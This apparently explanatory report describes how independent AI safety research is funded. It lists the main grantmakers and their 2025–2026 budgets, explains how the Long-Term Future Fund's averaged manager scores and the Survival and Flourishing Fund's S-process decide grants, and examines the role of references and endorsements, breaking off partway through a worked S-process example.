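# Funding independent AI safety research: the main grant sources, how proposals are judged, and the role of community endorsement

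## Who funds AI safety research outside the large laboratories

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or because the systems act in ways their makers did not intend. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ many of the people who do it. Others work at universities and nonprofit institutes, and some work on their own. These unaffiliated researchers and most of the nonprofits get their money mainly from philanthropy, most of it from a few very large donors.

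### What an unaffiliated researcher needs money for

Grants for independent AI safety research mostly pay a salary, and applicants commonly add equipment, conference travel and computing to the same request. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, an older first-person guide, equates independence with self-employment "and everything that goes with it". The researcher who wrote it expected to earn about $90,000 that year, spent about a day on each grant application and typically had a decision in about a month. This researcher did get funded, and a newcomer's experience may be very different.

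Computing costs vary widely. A theorist may need only a laptop, while experiments on the most capable models need access to those models and a lot of hardware. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million gift to an outside research fund, described such experiments as "often difficult for independent researchers to explore".

A grantmaker (a person or organisation that decides which projects receive philanthropic money) may pay only registered charities. Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety* describes setting up a charity as complex, expensive and slow. The usual solution is a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers a grant for a person or project without charitable status. According to Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal Sponsorships for AI Safety Research*, the sponsor holds the funds, provides contracts,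 makes it possible to pay salaries and expenses, files the returns and checks that the money serves a charitable purpose.

The fiscal sponsor Ashgro typically charges 5–10% of a project's revenue, or $3,000 to $6,000 on a $60,000 grant. Sponsorship also takes away some independence. Under the form that *How to accelerate your new EA organization with fiscal sponsorship* describes, the sponsor has ultimate control over the project's assets and formally employs the people working on it, including the researcher.

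Ordinary academic grants mostly do not suit independent researchers. *Chapter I* of the proposal guide of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a large federal funder of basic research, states that unaffiliated individuals cannot receive NSF money directly, because recipients must show that they can comply with federal accounting and audit rules. NSF advises such people to join an organisation that can. It also does not encourage graduate students to submit research proposals, and suggests that they work as assistants to faculty members. When NSF put $20 million into an AI safety programme over 2023 and 2024, it took proposals from universities and nonprofits in the United States, but not from individuals.

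Philanthropic money is more flexible, and it reaches researchers by several routes. Some funders take applications all year. Others publish a request for proposals, a public call for applications on stated subjects, usually with a deadline. A donor can also give a budget to a regrantor, who awards grants on their own judgement. Manifund, a website where projects ask for money in public, gives each regrantor $100,000 or more to make early-stage grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Many of the largest grants start without an application. A funder's staff decide what they want to exist and look for someone to build it.

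### The main funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the most complete recent list of AI safety funders. The table gives its figures as of 1 November 2026. The last column summarizes its notes on how to apply, and the totals are sums of the rows.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 giving | Grants in 2025 | Expected 2026 giving | Can an individual apply unasked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
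| Coefficient Giving | Formerly Open Philanthropy; mainly the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna | $409M | 232 | $1B | Only under open calls, mostly for programmes and new organisations |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | 0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | Unknown | $200M | Only under occasional calls; none open |
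| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | Unknown | $100M | By email, but most proposals get no reply |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with British and Swedish entities | Unknown | Unknown | $100M | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | 88 | $64M | Yes, with a fiscal sponsor |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform, announced in July 2026, where donors share applications and evaluators | $0 | 0 | $45M | Yes |
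| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Multi-donor fund with about one member of staff | ~$15M | Unknown | $40M | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | 27 | $20M | Only under calls, mostly for academics; none open |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes small grants | ~$0 | ~0 | $11M | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin fund, launched in September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | ~$10M | Yes |
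| Manifund | Public funding platform | $6M | 144 | $8M | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026 | $1.2M | 20 | $4M | Yes |
| Total | | ~$566M | | ~$1.85B | |

The 2025 figures for Coefficient, SFF, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund come from lists of actual grants. Much of the rest is softer, especially for 2026:

- The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's guess. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", and by November it had still not published a list of them.
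- Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.
- Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit, and it seems to cover all of the organisation's subjects, which include animal welfare.
- Astralis planned to "mobilize" about $100 million in 2026, according to a job advertisement. The same advertisement gave $100 million in grants as the goal for 2027, so the table probably overstates what Astralis will pay out this year.
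- AISTOF publishes no annual figures. The $40 million comes from private communications, whereas Manifund's own database of grants, Trace, has an estimate of $25 million.
- Lightcone Commons expects its first round to come to about $45 million, but had published no results by November.
- Schmidt's 2026 figure is a guess, since it has not published totals for its calls. GTR's comes from spreading a pledge of €50 million over three to seven years.
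- For BlueDot and Manifund, the bulletin stretches ten months of giving to twelve. BlueDot's grants also cover biosecurity.

SFF's row needs a different correction because SFF also funds other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that about 86% of SFF's 2025 funding went to AI. This figure is the average of a low and a high estimate, calculated after assigning each grantee to one or two causes.

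Some dollars appear in the table twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years in 2025, and BlueDot makes its own grants. AISTOF paid out $2.77 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, when Manifund's total was $7.05 million. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million of its remaining money into the first Lightcone Commons round. Manifund judges that such overlaps don't change the overall picture, and the figures support this, since the overlaps are a few million dollars each in a total of nearly $2 billion. The effect on the small funds is large, though, as over a third of the money Manifund moved in 2026 may also be counted in AISTOF's row.

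The table omits public programmes, the safety teams that AI companies fund themselves, and many small or narrowly focused funders.

### How much depends on Coefficient Giving

Coefficient accounts for roughly 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. The 2025 share uses a figure of $409 million, which combines Coefficient's AI fund with its fund for global catastrophic risks more broadly. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), its head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking gives a 2025 figure of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building institutions). Using that figure would lower the 2025 share to 69%.

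The 2026 figure is less certain. Manifund describes the $1 billion as Coefficient's allocation for all catastrophic risks, which would include pandemics. According to the September post, Coefficient is on track to commit over $1 billion to its AI work alone, with more than $150 million for biosecurity counted separately. The post is probably right, since it is closer to the source. Even if Manifund's description is correct and $150 million of the billion is for biosecurity, Coefficient would still account for half of the expected total.

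The money also comes from fewer people than a count of rows suggests. Moskovitz and Tuna have contributed most of what Coefficient has given away. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its 2026 main round, and Tallinn is paying the other $34 million. Both men are funding the first round of Lightcone Commons. An applicant to Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons is therefore seeking money that comes largely from the same two fortunes, though three sets of judges decide who gets it. Applying to all three is worthwhile because the judges may well disagree, but it offers much less protection if one of the donors changes his mind.

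### Growth since 2014

In *Changes in Funding in the AI Safety Field* (2017), the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) added up the budgets of organisations working explicitly on the risk from superintelligent machines. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of today's funders and evaluators come from it. These budgets totalled $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The total rose to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some programme in the field. The often-quoted $9 million for 2017 was a forecast, which CEA called "a very loose guess", and it included an estimated $2.1 million for researchers inside companies.

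Funding for AI safety research grew unevenly up to 2024. The FTX Future Fund gave away tens of millions of dollars in 2022 but closed that year, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. For 2024, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives a total of $111 million, including $64 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), $13 million from SFF and $10 million from NSF. That total is probably too low, because Coefficient Giving puts its own commitments for that year at $168 million. Replacing the $64 million with that number brings the total to about $216 million. On this basis, funding rose by a factor of about two and a half in 2025, rather than the factor of five implied by the $111 million total.

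Growth in 2026 has been faster still. Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in the whole of 2025. It says that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and that it wants the field to be ready for a wave of new donors that may follow. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, attributes that expected wave to the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. The expected total for 2026 is about two hundred times CEA's forecast for 2017, but part of the difference comes from how the money is counted. CEA tried to count money in the year when people did the work, whereas Coefficient counts all of a three-year grant in the year it commits the money. Researchers will spend much of the 2026 money in 2027 and 2028.

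### Most of the money goes to organisations

Six funders are open to individuals: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give $142 million in 2026, which is just under 8% of the table's total and less than Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution. SFF (2026) says it cannot recommend money for an individual who lacks an agreement with a fiscal sponsor, and its 2026 main round recommended 115 grants to 114 organisations. Without SFF, the sum is $78 million, or about 4%. The amount available to individuals is smaller still, because all of these funders also pay organisations. Lightcone Commons accepts individuals without charitable status (Habryka, *Lightcone Commons*, 2026), but it has not yet published how much of its first round went to them.

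Average grant sizes show the same divide. Based on the totals in the table, the average grant was about $1.8 million for Coefficient in 2025, $398,000 for SFF and $42,000 for Manifund. BlueDot, which aims its grants at individuals and new projects, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, totaling $9.15 million, or about $7,200 each. Of these, 1,181 were "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000, and 95 were grants for people changing careers, averaging nearly $60,000.

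Staff time explains a good part of this. Coefficient Giving says it is the main limit on how much the organisation can do. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 people working on AI safety, including support staff, which comes to about $13 million in grants per person per year. To give away that much in grants of BlueDot's average size, each person would have to make more than 1,800 grants a year. The more than $70 million that Coefficient staff recommended for Redwood Research over two years is roughly ten thousand times BlueDot's average grant. An award that large takes more scrutiny than a small one, but far less than ten thousand times as much.

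Some of the money for organisations reaches individuals as wages, fellowships or small grants from bodies like BlueDot. The small sources also matter more than their size suggests, because new organisations often start with their money. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* gives the example of Timaeus, a research group that began with $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023 and later merged with Resolution, the recipient of the $160 million. Manifund chose that example for a fundraising appeal, so it shows that a group can grow this way, but not how often that happens.

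### Four questions about any funder

The table shows how much each funder gives but not how an applicant gets chosen. Four questions bring out most of the differences.

1. Who may apply? The range runs from Astralis, which takes no unsolicited requests, to BlueDot, whose shortest form takes about 15 minutes. A funder with an open form may still exclude people through its legal requirements, as SFF does.
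2. Who decides? It may be paid staff, a regrantor acting alone, or a group of part-time evaluators, the people who assess applications for a funder.
3. By what rule? Suppose one evaluator thinks a proposal brilliant and three think it weak. It will probably fail if the funder averages their scores, and it may do well if any one of them can commit money.
4. What does an endorsement change? Community endorsement means public or private support from recognised people in the field, such as a reference, a comment or an earlier grant. It may bring a project to a grantmaker's notice, raise its score, or have no effect. This is the hardest of the four to answer from outside, since a strong researcher tends to collect both endorsements and grants, and the one need not have caused the other.

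Four funders can serve as short first cases.

Macroscopic, founded in 2019 and formerly called Polaris Ventures, funds work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems, with grants of $100,000 to $15 million. Its staff find most grantees themselves. Anyone may send them a proposal, but they do not answer most of those they receive. The $100,000 minimum would rule out many individual projects. Applicants with larger projects presumably have a much better chance if the staff, or someone they consult, already know of them.

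JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, founded AISTOF in 2023 to fill urgent gaps quickly. The fund has about one full-time worker and has made more than 150 grants. It has no application form, but Manifund suggests posting a proposal on Manifund's own site, where AISTOF made 28 grants in the first ten months of 2026. Zhang also sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' programme on trustworthy AI, so his opinion of a project may count at both organisations.

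The GTR AI Safety Fund is much easier to approach. The German technology investor Jan Beckers launched it in September 2026 with a pledge of €50 million. It says it funds people rather than set projects, at any career stage and in any country. Applicants can send a one- to three-page proposal and a CV at any time, and the fund aims to reply within 21 days with a decision or an invitation to a call. It also accepts nominations, so people can formally endorse a researcher. The fund has not said publicly how much weight nominations carry, and it is too new to have a track record under this scheme.

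The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, does not appear in the table. It received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million in 2021, but its list of grants for 2025 has only eight entries, totalling $7.08 million. The largest were $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and $1.95 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. CEA credits FLI's grants with setting off the growth of small technical safety projects in 2016, but unaffiliated researchers cannot currently apply to FLI for money to do that kind of work. FLI does not accept unsolicited requests and has paused its PhD fellowship while it reassesses the programme. Its one open scheme pays people who make media about AI safety.

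## The Long-Term Future Fund: averaged scores from part-time managers

Between 2017 and August 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million. It was one of the Effective Altruism Funds (EA Funds), a group of donor-supported funds now run by CEA. It covered anything that might affect the long-term future, including pandemics, but in its later years most of the money went to AI safety. Most of the managers who chose the grants had other jobs in the field, and in 2023 they typically spent three to ten hours a week on the fund. They explained many of their decisions publicly and in far more detail than most funders do.

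### From application to payment

By 2023 anyone could apply at any time through an online form. The chair assigned each application to one manager, called the principal investigator, who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and gave it a score from -5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. If the average passed the funding threshold, the managers recommended the grant. The charity that housed the fund then did legal checks before paying. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 until July 2023, when the managers raised it to 2.9 because they had more good applications and fewer donations than before.

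The table works through some invented cases with three managers.

| Scores | Average | Passes 2.0? | Passes 2.5? | Passes 2.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5, 2.5, 1 | 2.67 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5, 2, 2 | 3.00 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5, 5, -3 | 2.33 | Yes | No | No |
| 5, 0, 0 | 1.67 | No | No | No |

The scores in the top row add up to 8, for an average of 2.67. At a threshold of 2.9, the principal investigator could not get this project funded even by raising the 4.5 to a 5, because the average would be only 2.83. A project that all three managers find fairly good does better. One strongly opposed manager can also block a project that the other two think is superb.

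*May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes a general policy of leaning towards a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral. The managers reasoned that strong individual excitement is better than mild consensus at finding the rare project with a very large effect. This policy is hard to reconcile with the bottom row of the table unless neutral managers gave scores near the threshold rather than near zero. That seems likely, because the managers used scores mainly to settle whether a grant would pass, and they scored clear cases less carefully.

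The fund approved a $99,330 grant this way to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for people entering the field. The principal investigator strongly supported it, but two other managers examined it in detail and were not convinced that it met the bar. Some managers worried that the group was running too many projects at once, and that newcomers introduced to AI safety through weak material might think less of the field. The grant passed in a vote among the managers. Zhang and colleagues do not give the scores, but roughly 5, 2 and 2 would produce this result.

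Averaging mattered less than the formal rule suggests, and mainly in contested cases. In 2023 most applications were reviewed by only one manager, with the chair as a second reader, so a typical applicant's result depended heavily on which manager got the application.

### What persuaded the managers in 2019

In April 2019 the managers recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. At that time they combined independent votes with discussion, and any manager could veto a grant. CEA paid 21 of the grants, worth $875,150, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). Private donors paid for the other two, one of which had failed CEA's legal requirements for grants to individuals. The manager keenest on each grant usually wrote the explanation for it, and the managers were unusually frank about what they counted as evidence.

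Alex Turner, a PhD student, received $30,000 to work on ways of limiting an AI system's side effects. Oliver Habryka, the manager who recommended him, admired how Turner had publicly worked through mathematics textbooks on the forum LessWrong, asked for feedback early and quickly produced new ideas. But Habryka doubted that this line of research would achieve much, so he asked other researchers whose judgement he trusted, and they were excited about it. Habryka wrote, more directly than most funders have, that without their endorsement he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one as large.

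Personal acquaintance also counted. Another manager, Alex Zhu, recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers, saying of each that their research direction was promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. He had founded a company with one of them, Anand Srinivasan. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were to assess the quality of the work, which provided some outside check, but only after the money had been paid.

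Habryka was more hesitant about a $20,000 grant to Connor Flexman, who lived in the same group house. He had seen no concrete evidence of Flexman's competence that an outsider could verify. He relied on his own impression, other people's views and a strong recommendation from John Salvatier, who wanted to work with Flexman. To his credit, Habryka disclosed all of this, but a stranger with as little evidence would have had a much harder time getting funded.

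Managers often cited past work and references together. For Shahar Avin, who received $40,000 for research expenses, the manager Matt Wage cited an earlier report and recommendations from several trusted people. For Jacob L., who was building a forecasting platform, Habryka did not assess the $27,000 grant in detail because two other organisations had already investigated the project. That saved time and was probably sensible for a small grant. But if each funder reasons this way, the result is an information cascade, in which each funder follows earlier decisions and sets aside their own evidence, and several grants may rest on one investigation.

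Habryka also argued openly for favouring people already in the network. Tegan McCaslin received $30,000 for research on AI forecasting after leaving a research group. Habryka thought that helping her find a new place would take fewer resources than starting with an equally skilled outsider, who would need a few years to understand the community and earn its trust. This argument has some force for a funder with little time, but favouring insiders also makes an outsider's first grant the hardest to get, whatever the quality of the proposal.

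Endorsement was not a strict requirement. Habryka recommended $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give books to mathematics olympiad participants, although he did not know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of the team. He called this the weakest part of the case for the grant, but was somewhat reassured that the team was cooperating with two groups that had done similar work.

After the next round, in August 2019, a reader pointed out in *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest* that most of the independent AI safety researchers who had received grants had little or no online presence. Habryka replied that he was usually excited when active online contributors applied, but that few did, and that some of the grants had come from Zhu's networking. One online contributor then said they had applied and been turned down. They had no references because they knew few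 people in the research community, which fits the worry about networks. But they also had no public posts at the time and had put little effort into the application, so their example doesn't prove that networks were the reason.

Turner's later grants show how a track record can replace an initial endorsement. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists a further grant to him of $220,000 for a year's research, approved but not yet paid. Habryka still disagreed with Turner's choice of directions, but now relied on the work itself, which had taught him more than he expected. He thought the fund's grants to Turner were probably among its best in recent years. In the same report, Thomas Larsen, another manager, supported $167,480 for four people with no established research record, partly because two known researchers had given them strong references. References seem to have mattered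 most where a manager had little else to go on or could not judge the work, as Habryka said of Vanessa Kosoy's highly technical research, for which he recommended $100,000.

### What a higher threshold cuts

In 2023 the managers published fictional grants to show donors what their money would buy. They ranked real applications from the previous six months by average score, picked some at random at each level, and altered and blended them. Three of the results, with the fund's budget over six months, give an idea of the scale:

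- With only $100,000 to spend, the fund would still pay $55,000 for a highly recommended graduate with a PhD in theoretical computer science to spend a year looking for new ways in which advanced models fail.
- With $5 million, which corresponds to a threshold of 2.5, it would also pay $75,000 for a gifted recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety tests for nine months.
- With $7.5 million, or a threshold of 2.0, it would add $85,000 for a computer science PhD to move into a new area of theory after an earlier training grant had produced no substantial results.

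Raising the threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 removes the last of these. At 2.9, some applications like the one from the master's graduate would also fail. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the higher bar adopted at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants from earlier that year. By mid-2023 they had also put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that had passed.

In one type of borderline case, the protégé of a fairly prominent researcher asks for 6 to 12 months' pay to work on a project that the mentor likes but that does not excite the fund's managers. Linchuan Zhang, a manager, guessed that the median application of this kind, and others from similarly promising but unexceptional recent graduates, would score a little below 2.5 and just above 2.0. Such an application could therefore have been rejected in 2023 despite the mentor's support, although it would have been accepted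 a year earlier.

The managers rarely calculated a grant's expected benefit. One of them guessed that they did so explicitly for 5–20% of grants. In the discussion of the April 2023 report, another described comparing an application with a break-even grant, which is only just worth making at the current threshold. If the application costs *X* times as much as the break-even grant, the manager asks whether *C* grants like the application would be better than *X* × *C* break-even grants, choosing *C* so that both are whole numbers.

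For example, if the break-even grant is $40,000 and the applicant wants $100,000, then *X* is 2.5. If *C* is 2, the manager compares two grants like the application with five break-even grants, each option totaling $200,000. The application passes if the two grants look better. This method accounts for cost and is easier to picture than value per dollar, but the answer still depends on the manager's sense of what a typical break-even grant achieves. That sense comes from experience, which managers may not have had much time to build up because they work part-time and turnover is high.

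### Acceptance rates and grant sizes

| Period | Grants paid | Total | Average grant | Share of applications accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | ~$1.3M | ~$38,000 | ~16% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16M | ~$37,000 | 37.4% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.36M | ~$38,000 | 19.3% |
| 2025 | 20 | $1.2M | ~$60,000 | Unknown |

The averages are the totals divided by the number of grants. The 2020 share is grants divided by applications received, while the other two shares come from the payout reports and include applications that the managers rejected without a full review. Without those applications, the acceptance rates were 50.0% in the 2022–23 period and 23.7% in the next period. The higher threshold must explain much of this drop.

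Average grant size hardly changed before 2025, but individual grants varied widely. In 2022 and 2023, they included $745 to support someone on a training programme and $316,000 for MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors. Habryka's rule of thumb was to pay researchers 30% less than the industry salary. He wanted good people to be able to afford the work without the pay attracting applicants who mainly wanted easy money.

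### Slow replies, conflicts of interest and missing write-ups

Applicants complained most about speed. The median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days, but the average over all time was 54 days because some people waited far longer. One applicant from April 2023 had emailed twice over four months without an answer, and a manager apologised for the delay.

Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund from 2021 to 2023, took much of the blame. She had replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications, which brought in good projects that other funders missed. But applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, and managers with other full-time jobs struggled to keep track of the deadlines. EA Funds had one full-time employee. The collapse of the FTX exchange in November 2022 sent more applicants to the fund and made each decision harder. Bergal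 suggested hiring a full-time chair or more managers, or changing the system. Zhang later joined full-time.

Conflicts of interest were harder to fix because the field was so small. In 2019 a manager with a possible conflict left a note beside the application in a shared spreadsheet, and the others decided whether that person should withdraw from the vote. If a conflicted manager's vote had made a difference, the managers disclosed the conflict and sometimes added an assessment by someone less involved. Habryka thought the veto power gave further protection, though there was no formal policy yet. These safeguards are reasonable against one manager favouring a friend, but they do much less when the managers share the same friends and the same ideas of what good research looks like. One former manager had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision,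 and decided not to return partly for that reason.

The fund also had close links with its largest donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which supplied about 45% of its money in 2022 and employed its chair. According to *EA Funds organisational update*, staff at both organisations set out in 2023 to separate them further. Open Philanthropy moved to giving two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million, and donors used the whole match. A researcher whom Open Philanthropy had turned down could then expect a more independent second opinion from the fund, though much of the fund's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

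Public explanations became scarcer as the fund grew. Habryka was already writing less in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) report, citing the pandemic and his decision to spend less time on the fund. Bergal later stopped requiring detailed reports because she preferred that overstretched managers make more good grants. She also let grantees ask for privacy, and 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, did so in the 2022–23 period. The report by Zhang and colleagues, which ends in March 2024, was the last one with written explanations. After that, donors could no longer use the explanations to check the managers' judgement, and applicants no longer had their best guide to what the managers wanted.

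### Why the fund closed

Manifund puts the fund's giving at $5–6 million a year through 2024. Giving fell to $1.2 million in 2025, well before the fund formally closed in August 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, gave his reasons for the closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and noted that other managers might see some of them differently.

One was that the managers had other projects, such as Lightcone Commons, which Habryka had just started. Parikh thought such projects would often do more good than direct grantmaking. He also doubted that full-time grantmakers develop deep views of a field, because they spend too little time doing research or building organisations. The LTFF had relied on part-time managers for this reason, but the people who knew enough to judge applications well were also the most likely to be needed elsewhere.

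Parikh said that many of the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy advocacy, were legally complex for CEA or a risk to its reputation. They took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself narrowing what he would consider. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to keep working under it. The problem dated back to at least 2019, as the rejected individual grant from that year shows.

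The fund probably did not close for lack of money. It had about $3.7 million left when it closed, three times what it had granted in 2025. In 2023 the managers had too little money to fund all the projects they liked. By 2026 they had enough for many more grants than they were making, so time and willingness seem to have limited their grantmaking more than money did.

Parikh chose not to hand over the name because he thought the track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. A new team using the name would have started with a reputation it had not earned. His choice was fair to donors, but the old team's own claim to the whole record is less clear, because Wage, Bergal and several other managers who had chosen many of the grants behind that reputation had left over the years. People also disagreed about the value of individual successes. Zhang thought that independent researchers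 funded by the LTFF had contributed to some of the most meaningful progress of 2023 in understanding how language models work. A senior researcher who read a draft strongly disagreed and thought that similar work at Anthropic was far more valuable.

About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through the first Lightcone Commons round, where LTFF managers would help decide which projects to fund. The other $0.9 million was a seed grant for a successor. Lightcone Commons waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One reader welcomed this but pointed out that bias in who got the money was a greater risk, since many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people awarding it.

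### The Transformative AI Fund

In August 2026, EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund as the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs it full-time, with Parikh as an adviser. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000 for individuals, new organisations and new projects at existing ones. Applications are always open. The fund covers pandemics and nuclear weapons only where they overlap with AI, so researchers on those subjects have lost more from the change than AI safety researchers have.

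The LTFF's worst weakness was unreliable replies, which a full-time head should improve. But a very small team cannot have expertise in every research area. It may rely on references even more than the old managers did, and there will be fewer colleagues to correct a wrong judgement. There is little evidence yet either way. By 1 November, the public database listed none of the new fund's grants, but it had no third-quarter grants for any EA fund. The application form warned of slower replies than usual. Lundin has promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026. The legal difficulties may also continue, since the new fund is also part of CEA, though Parikh says that CEA and EA Funds are working to reduce them.

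Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had relied on its evaluation of the LTFF since 2023 when directing donations. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains that this evaluation does not carry over to the new Transformative AI Fund, which has a different team and scope. Giving What We Can plans to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, and until then it has no recommendation on it for donors to follow.

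### Applying without an introduction

Parikh wanted the successor to preserve a well-known place where individuals could apply at any time "without needing an introduction". This was a real benefit of the LTFF, because a researcher whom nobody at a fund has heard of has almost no chance if the fund finds its own grantees, however good the idea. The LTFF would consider such a person's application, and it funded roughly a fifth to a third of all applicants in the two periods from 2022 to early 2024. Connections still mattered, because the managers consulted people they trusted and a good reference could decide a close case.

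The worst funding gap for newcomers was probably in 2025, when the LTFF had nearly stopped making grants and BlueDot had barely begun. BlueDot, the GTR AI Safety Fund and Lightcone Commons are now open to individuals, so someone who wants a few thousand dollars or is changing careers is better off than in the LTFF's best years. It is less clear whether a researcher who needs about $40,000 to continue an existing project is better off. BlueDot's rapid grants are capped at $20,000, and its larger schemes are for career changes and new projects. The Transformative AI Fund also concentrates on early-stage work and has not yet published a grant.

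## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: funding by the most enthusiastic evaluator

Each evaluator at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), called a Recommender, directs part of the budget to whatever they personally value most, instead of voting on projects. SFF would therefore probably fund a project that one evaluator loved and two others thought worthless, while at the Long-Term Future Fund the same project would fail on its average score.

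SFF calls this method the S-process, where the S stands for "simulation". According to SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, the fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, developed it with Andrew Critch, Oliver Habryka and two others. The fullest description comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who published an account of his first round as an evaluator, in 2021. He has since taken part in three more rounds, and in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) he reported that the core of the process was unchanged except for a new preliminary screening of applications.

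### How a round works

1. Tallinn chooses the evaluators, usually between four and twelve. In 2021 he looked for a range of views and a mix of new and returning people, and left part of the choice to chance.
2. The evaluators look through the list of applicants and declare their conflicts of interest, and the group votes on each one. Someone with a conflict may answer questions about the applicant but cannot otherwise discuss it or give it money.
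3. For each applicant, an evaluator enters the value of the first dollar, the number of dollars beyond which more money would be useless, and the curvature of the line between those two points. This gives a marginal value function, a curve showing what the next dollar is worth at each level of funding.
4. The evaluators meet several times to discuss the applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses approval voting to pick the topics, so each person can back as many as they like. Everyone can change their curves until the end of the last meeting.
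5. Tallinn draws similar curves for the evaluators themselves, which determine how much money each one directs. In 2021 the most trusted evaluator directed about twice as much as the least trusted.
6. An algorithm then gives out the money in steps of $1,000. The evaluators take turns, and on each turn $1,000 goes to the project whose next dollar that evaluator values most. That project's next dollar is then worth a little less to everyone, and the turn passes on.
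7. Tallinn can adjust the results, and he has the final say on what to pay.

Evaluators can also recommend saving money for a later round. In 2021 the software treated this as one more applicant, called "hold", with its own curve.

The curves strongly affect grant sizes. By default, the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line, from *a* for the first dollar to zero at *L* dollars, so the next dollar after a grant of *x* is worth *a* × (1 − *x*/*L*). An evaluator keeps giving until this falls to *c*, the value of the best alternative, at a grant of *L* × (1 − *c*/*a*).

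Suppose an evaluator thinks two projects are equally good, valuing the first dollar to each at 10 and a dollar spent elsewhere at 5. Each project then receives half of the most it could use. If one could use at most $200,000 and the other $400,000, they receive $100,000 and $200,000. The second project gets twice as much only because it had a believable plan for using more money.

Mowshowitz therefore advised applicants to ask for a lot and be able to justify it. An evaluator can correct for the effect by reshaping the curve so that money keeps nearly all its value until just before the limit, then loses it abruptly. He considered this a rather dishonest hack, and thought the corrections evaluators did make were clearly too small. He regretted not giving more to the Topos Institute, a group of mathematicians whose work excited him, and blamed the default curves and the institute's reasonable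 request.

### One example under two rules

Suppose three evaluators, Ana, Ben and Cara, direct $50,000 each. Each rates a different project 5, and the other two evaluators rate that project 0. All three rate a fourth project 3. Each project needs $50,000, and its value per dollar stays constant up to that amount.

| Project | Ana | Ben | Cara | Average | Grant under the S-process | Grant if the average must reach 2.9 |
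|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's favourite | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | $50,000 | $0 |
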